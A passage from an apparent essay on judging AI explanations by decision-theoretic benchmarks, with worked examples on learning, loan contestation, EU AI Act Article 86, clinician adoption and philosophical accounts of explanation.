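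Even so, a later benefit could outweigh an immediate loss. If the 2-point drop on the assisted questions was real, each person gave on average 0.28 fewer correct answers over 14 questions. A gain of 8 points on each unaided decision would make up for that after four decisions, provided the skill lasted.

### An explanation worth nothing today and something tomorrow

The learning case fits into decision theory if the payoff covers more than one decision. Suppose a doctor sees one patient today with an AI's help and another tomorrow without it. Each patient is equally likely to have only a rash, only a fever, both or neither. The chance of a certain disease depends on only one of these symptoms, and is 80% with it and 20% without it. The doctor thinks each symptom is equally likely to be the one that matters. The AI predicts disease whenever the symptom that matters is present, and its explanation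 names that symptom.

Today the doctor should follow the prediction, which is right 80% of the time. The explanation changes neither this choice nor the doctor's belief about the patient, so it has no value for today's decision.

Tomorrow, a doctor who knows which symptom matters will be right 80% of the time. A doctor who does not know will be right 80% of the time if the patient has both symptoms or neither, but can only guess if the patient has just one, as half of all patients do. That averages 65%. An attentive doctor can sometimes work out which symptom matters from today's prediction. If today's patient has a rash and no fever and the AI predicts disease, the rash must be the symptom that matters. The doctor can work this out whenever today's patient has just one symptom, so the attentive doctor will be right 72.5% of the time tomorrow, on average.

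| What the doctor does today | Accuracy today | Accuracy tomorrow without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the prediction without looking at the symptoms | 80% | 65% |
| Compares the prediction with the symptoms | 80% | 72.5% |
| Reads and remembers the explanation | 80% | 80% |

If the doctor will make $n$ later decisions without the AI, the value of the explanation is

$$\underbrace{(R_1^{Z}-R_1)}_{\text{today}}+n\,\underbrace{(R_2^{Z}-R_2)}_{\text{each later decision}},$$

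where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the expected payoffs today and on each later decision, and the superscript $Z$ means that the doctor saw the explanation. For the attentive doctor this is 0 + 7.5$n$ points, and for the inattentive doctor 0 + 15$n$. Proposition 1 does not rule this out, because it assumes someone who already knows which symptom matters.

The example also suggests why the benefit depends on how people behave. An attentive doctor who had seen predictions for five patients would have only a 1 in 32 chance of still not knowing which symptom mattered, so the explanation would add less than half a point to each later decision. A doctor who never compared predictions with cases would still gain 15 points, but may not read explanations either, just as participants in the nutrition study didn't when they had a recommendation to follow.

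To use this method, a researcher must estimate how often people will have to decide without the AI and how long they will remember what they learned. If the AI is always available and stays as good as it is today, the explanation in the example is still worthless. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study of accountants whose loss of skill became apparent only after their firm stopped using its software.

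### Writing other purposes as decision problems

Defenders of the benchmark can also treat other purposes of explanation as decision problems. Guo and colleagues argue that people can specify a decision problem for any use of an explanation in which someone acts while uncertain about a true state. The state does not have to be the outcome of the present case, and the decision-maker does not have to be the person the model advises. In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2022) likewise treats auditing a model, validating it, learning how the world works and advising people how to change an outcome as activities that end in a decision.

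| Purpose | Unknown state | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging (Guo and colleagues) | Correct labels of new cases | A repaired model | Accuracy of the repaired model |
| Auditing (Guo and colleagues) | Which bias affected the training data | Which bias to report | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Contesting a loan refusal (Watson) | Whether the refusal was biased | Sue or not | The applicant's gains and costs |
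| Changing the lender's answer (Watson) | Whether the lender will approve | Improve education, income or credit | Approval, minus the cost of the change |

Guo and colleagues think having to fill in such a table is useful. For example, a developer might use explanations to find out what concepts a model has learned. The payoff could reward naming those concepts correctly or the resulting improvement in the model. Both are legitimate, but Guo and colleagues consider the improvement more convincing evidence that the explanation was useful. Without a task, it is unclear what a failed explanation failed to do, and Hullman complains that many papers on explanation methods do not clearly identify one, or test only whether people understand the explanation or find it intuitive.

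This reply is strong because it turns a vague promise of "understanding" into a claim that a study could refute. But a decision problem can be formally correct and still give the wrong ceiling. In the debugging problem, the ideal decision-maker knows how cases relate to labels, so it can pick the best possible model without an explanation. A real developer needs explanations because they don't know how cases relate to labels. To value the explanation, the researcher has to model the developer's uncertainty about the fault, just as the two-day example models the doctor's uncertainty about the symptoms.

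The auditing problem avoids this difficulty, as the earlier audit of models trained on toxic comments showed. It suits tests in which researchers planted the bias and so know the right answer. But in a real audit, the model might have a problem that nobody thought to list as a possible bias, and the benchmark would give no credit to an explanation that exposed it.

In an earlier version of the paper, two of the examples do not quite fit the definitions. In one, a refused loan applicant chooses how to change their application, and the state is the gap between the prediction they want and the one they then get. That gap results from the applicant's action, but a state must have a probability before anyone acts. Making the lender's model the unknown state could fix this. In the other, a developer chooses which features a model should use, and the payoff is minus the model's accuracy, which would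 reward the least accurate model. This is surely a slip, but it shows that translating a purpose into a decision problem takes care.

Applicants also need different explanations depending on what they want to do. SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, which doesn't help someone with an average credit score who wants to know why it isn't higher. Watson's method compares the applicant with cases chosen to suit the applicant's question. If the applicant wants a comparison only with people of similar age and income, for instance, the method attributes none of the difference to those two features.

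### Saving time and effort

The usual payoff ignores how long the person takes to decide. Suppose a moderator takes 60 seconds per review and is right 80% of the time. With highlighted words, the moderator takes 40 seconds and is right just as often, and so gets 72 reviews right in an hour instead of 48.

Researchers can include time savings by subtracting a penalty for time from the payoff, or by scoring a whole hour's work. The behavioral value then becomes positive. The ceiling is still an upper limit, but it is less useful because the ideal decision-maker reads a review instantly, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how much time an explanation could save. Estimating that would require a theory of how long people take to reach a good answer, or a direct measurement.

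Researchers should measure time and effort, because explanations can increase or reduce both. In the earlier study of persuasive explanations, people took longer to answer, while some of Bansal and colleagues' participants said that highlights helped them read faster. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in the mental effort participants reported, whether or not they had the AI and whichever explanation they saw.

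### When the person affected is not the person deciding

A loan officer and a loan applicant may read the same explanation but have different payoffs. Suppose 10% of a lender's refusals are biased. Suing costs an applicant \$1,000, and the applicant will recover \$6,000 if the refusal was biased. Without an explanation, the applicant would lose \$400 on average by suing, and so does nothing.

Now suppose the lender must explain each refusal, and the explanation mentions the applicant's postcode in 80% of biased refusals and 20% of fair ones. An applicant who sees the postcode should put the chance of bias at about 31% and sue. Applicants therefore sue over 26% of refusals and receive compensation for 8% of all refusals. The explanation is worth 0.08 × 6,000 − 0.26 × 1,000 = \$220 per refusal to applicants, while the lender loses \$480 per refusal in compensation. The explanation has no value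 to the loan officer, who has already decided.

Each of these figures comes from a well-defined decision problem, so the difficulty is choosing whose payoff to use. Adding them up does not solve this. The compensation only moves money from the lender to the applicant, so the total is a loss of \$260, the average cost of suing, and the explanation would count as a waste.

A lender who expects to give reasons may stop making biased refusals. The benchmark leaves out this important reason for requiring explanations because it treats the joint distribution of signals and states as fixed, while accountability is meant to change it. A researcher could model the lender as a second decision-maker who reacts to the requirement, but would then need more than the benchmark's ceiling, which applies to one person facing fixed odds. The lender also has an incentive to choose an explanation method that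 never mentions postcodes, and researchers will not notice this if they judge the method only by how well loan officers decide.

Watson's applicant uses an explanation and a criterion of fairness to judge whether the lender's refusal was biased. But two people who accept every fact about the lender's model may still disagree about whether using postcodes is unfair. Until they agree on a criterion, the benchmark has no true state against which to score the decision to sue.

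### Reasons that the law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations base on AI output. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for assessing credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations, notes that this right applies even when a human makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the EU's data protection law covers only fully automated decisions.

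The guide gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 applies. The EU's amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force shortly before then, on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the amendment kept the Act's general starting date and postponed only particular duties and types of system. The European Commission had proposed delaying Chapter III, on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for those in Annex III, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Parliament and the Council replaced this conditional timetable with fixed dates.

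Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed part, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical effect is somewhat uncertain because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, and an organisation might argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. People may also not know that they can ask for an explanation, because the related duty in Article 26(11) to inform them about the use of a high-risk system has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

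Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not require an explanation to improve anyone's decision, so an organisation could not refuse to give one on the grounds that a randomized experiment had found no benefit. A SHAP chart of the model's prediction would not necessarily satisfy the Article either, since the person is entitled to know what part the AI played in the organisation's decision, including what any human reviewer did with its output.

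A researcher could still write the duty to give reasons as a decision problem by adding a payoff for giving them, but the calculation would then only return the value the researcher had assigned. Unless the payoff also depended on the explanation's content, even an empty explanation would receive it.

Decision theory is more useful for testing whether an explanation is "meaningful". Researchers could give people refused applications, some containing an error such as someone else's missed payment, and ask whether they would appeal. The state is whether the file contains an error, and a good explanation should help people appeal in the right cases. An explanation method that failed this test would be hard to defend as meaningful, though passing it would not show that the organisation had met its whole duty.

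### Responsibility and respect

A reader of Hullman's blog post pointed out that a professional who is responsible for a decision may refuse to use an AI they cannot review. Suppose radiologists are right 80% of the time alone, 86% with an unexplained AI and 84% with an explained one. If 30% of them would use the unexplained AI and 80% would use the explained one, average accuracy would be 81.8% with the unexplained AI available and 83.2% with the explained one. Users are less accurate on average with the explained AI, but overall accuracy is higher because more radiologists use it. An experiment that assigns people to use an AI cannot detect this benefit, because participants cannot refuse the AI.

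Another reader argued that subjecting someone to an unexplained judgment violates "respect for persons", a principle from the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethics for research on human participants. The reader imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, the student might enrol out of indignation. She would then do worse on a benchmark that scores regret, although she may have good reasons for her choice.

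An ideal decision-maker never does worse by learning more, so a lower score after a truthful explanation means either that the student made a mistake or that the payoff left out something she cares about. Researchers cannot tell which from the score. They would have to ask her what she values, and the explanation may have changed that too. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should account for explanations when the decision problem may be misspecified. She added that few papers on explanation methods explore such cases, and that in most of them researchers struggle to state a goal even for tasks that suit optimization.

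Guo and colleagues also accept that explanations may play a very different role in some decisions. Past data may be a poor guide to the future, as when choosing which "disruptive" start-up to fund, or the decision may depend heavily on the individual who makes it. They suggest that checking several payoffs can help to some extent. Calculating the value for every payoff threshold deals with disagreement about how bad each mistake is, but not with disagreement about what counts as a mistake.

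This problem can arise even in a tidy experiment. In the exercise study, the right answer came from a model the researchers fitted to a kinesiology expert's choices. Participants were therefore learning to agree with the expert, which is a reasonable standard for choosing an exercise but would be more controversial for choosing a career.

### Understanding valued for itself

Several philosophical accounts of explanation also support the demand for a stated purpose. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Oliver Buchholz argues that the right method depends on what needs explaining, to whom and for what goal. Watson argues that some explanations are better than others, but that which ones are better depends on who is asking and why. On this view, a benchmark makes one goal precise.

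In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Andrés Páez argues that the purpose of an explanation is to make a model or decision understandable to the people concerned, so researchers must first say what it means to understand one. Guo and colleagues would agree that the goal needs a definition, but they treat understanding as a step towards a better outcome.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) treats an explanation as an answer to a "why" question. In its example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was in Rome. This is a good explanation if Bob didn't know about the trip, but a poor one if he knows that it rained in Rome all week.

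Suppose Bob doesn't know why Alice is tanned, and we represent his uncertainty with probabilities, much as the benchmark does. Alice tans if she was in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she went to a tanning salon. Given that she is tanned, there are five possible combinations of Rome, sun and salon. If these are equally likely, there is a 60% chance that it was sunny in Rome. If Bob also learns only that Alice was in Rome, three combinations remain, and the chance of sun is 67%. But if he learns that she is tanned *because* she was in Rome, he can also rule out the combination in which she was in Rome without sun and got her tan at the salon, so he knows that it was sunny.

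A benchmark whose state is whether Alice is tanned would give no value to an explanation of why she is tanned, since Bob can already see that she is. Similarly, a refused loan applicant already knows the lender's answer and wants to know what produced it. Such benchmarks exclude both cases because they assume that the purpose of a signal is to reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

Information can also be useful without explaining anything. Harding and colleagues discuss a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Hearing about the pills might make this less surprising to someone who knew that they prevent pregnancy but not that men cannot become pregnant. The pills still do not explain it, because they did not cause it. Similarly, the probability that a prediction is right can be very valuable to a decision-maker without explaining why the model made that prediction.

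Researchers can test whether someone understands a model by asking what it would have predicted for a changed case. As a decision problem, the state is the model's prediction for that case, the action is the person's guess, and a proper scoring rule rewards accurate answers. This fits the philosophical idea, which Harding and colleagues draw on, that explaining something means helping people answer what-if questions about it. The score would give understanding a measurable value even if the person never used it later. But the score would depend on which questions the researcher chose, and someone who could predict the model's answers might not understand what caused them.

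Asking people how well they understand is not a substitute for such a test. In the exercise study, how much participants learned did not correlate with how competent they felt, and had a very weak negative correlation with how much they enjoyed the task (r = −0.09). But feelings may be the right thing to measure if the goal is for people to feel in control of a decision. Participants who saw a contrastive explanation before answering felt freer in their choices than those who saw the usual kind of explanation, and about as free as those who had no AI.
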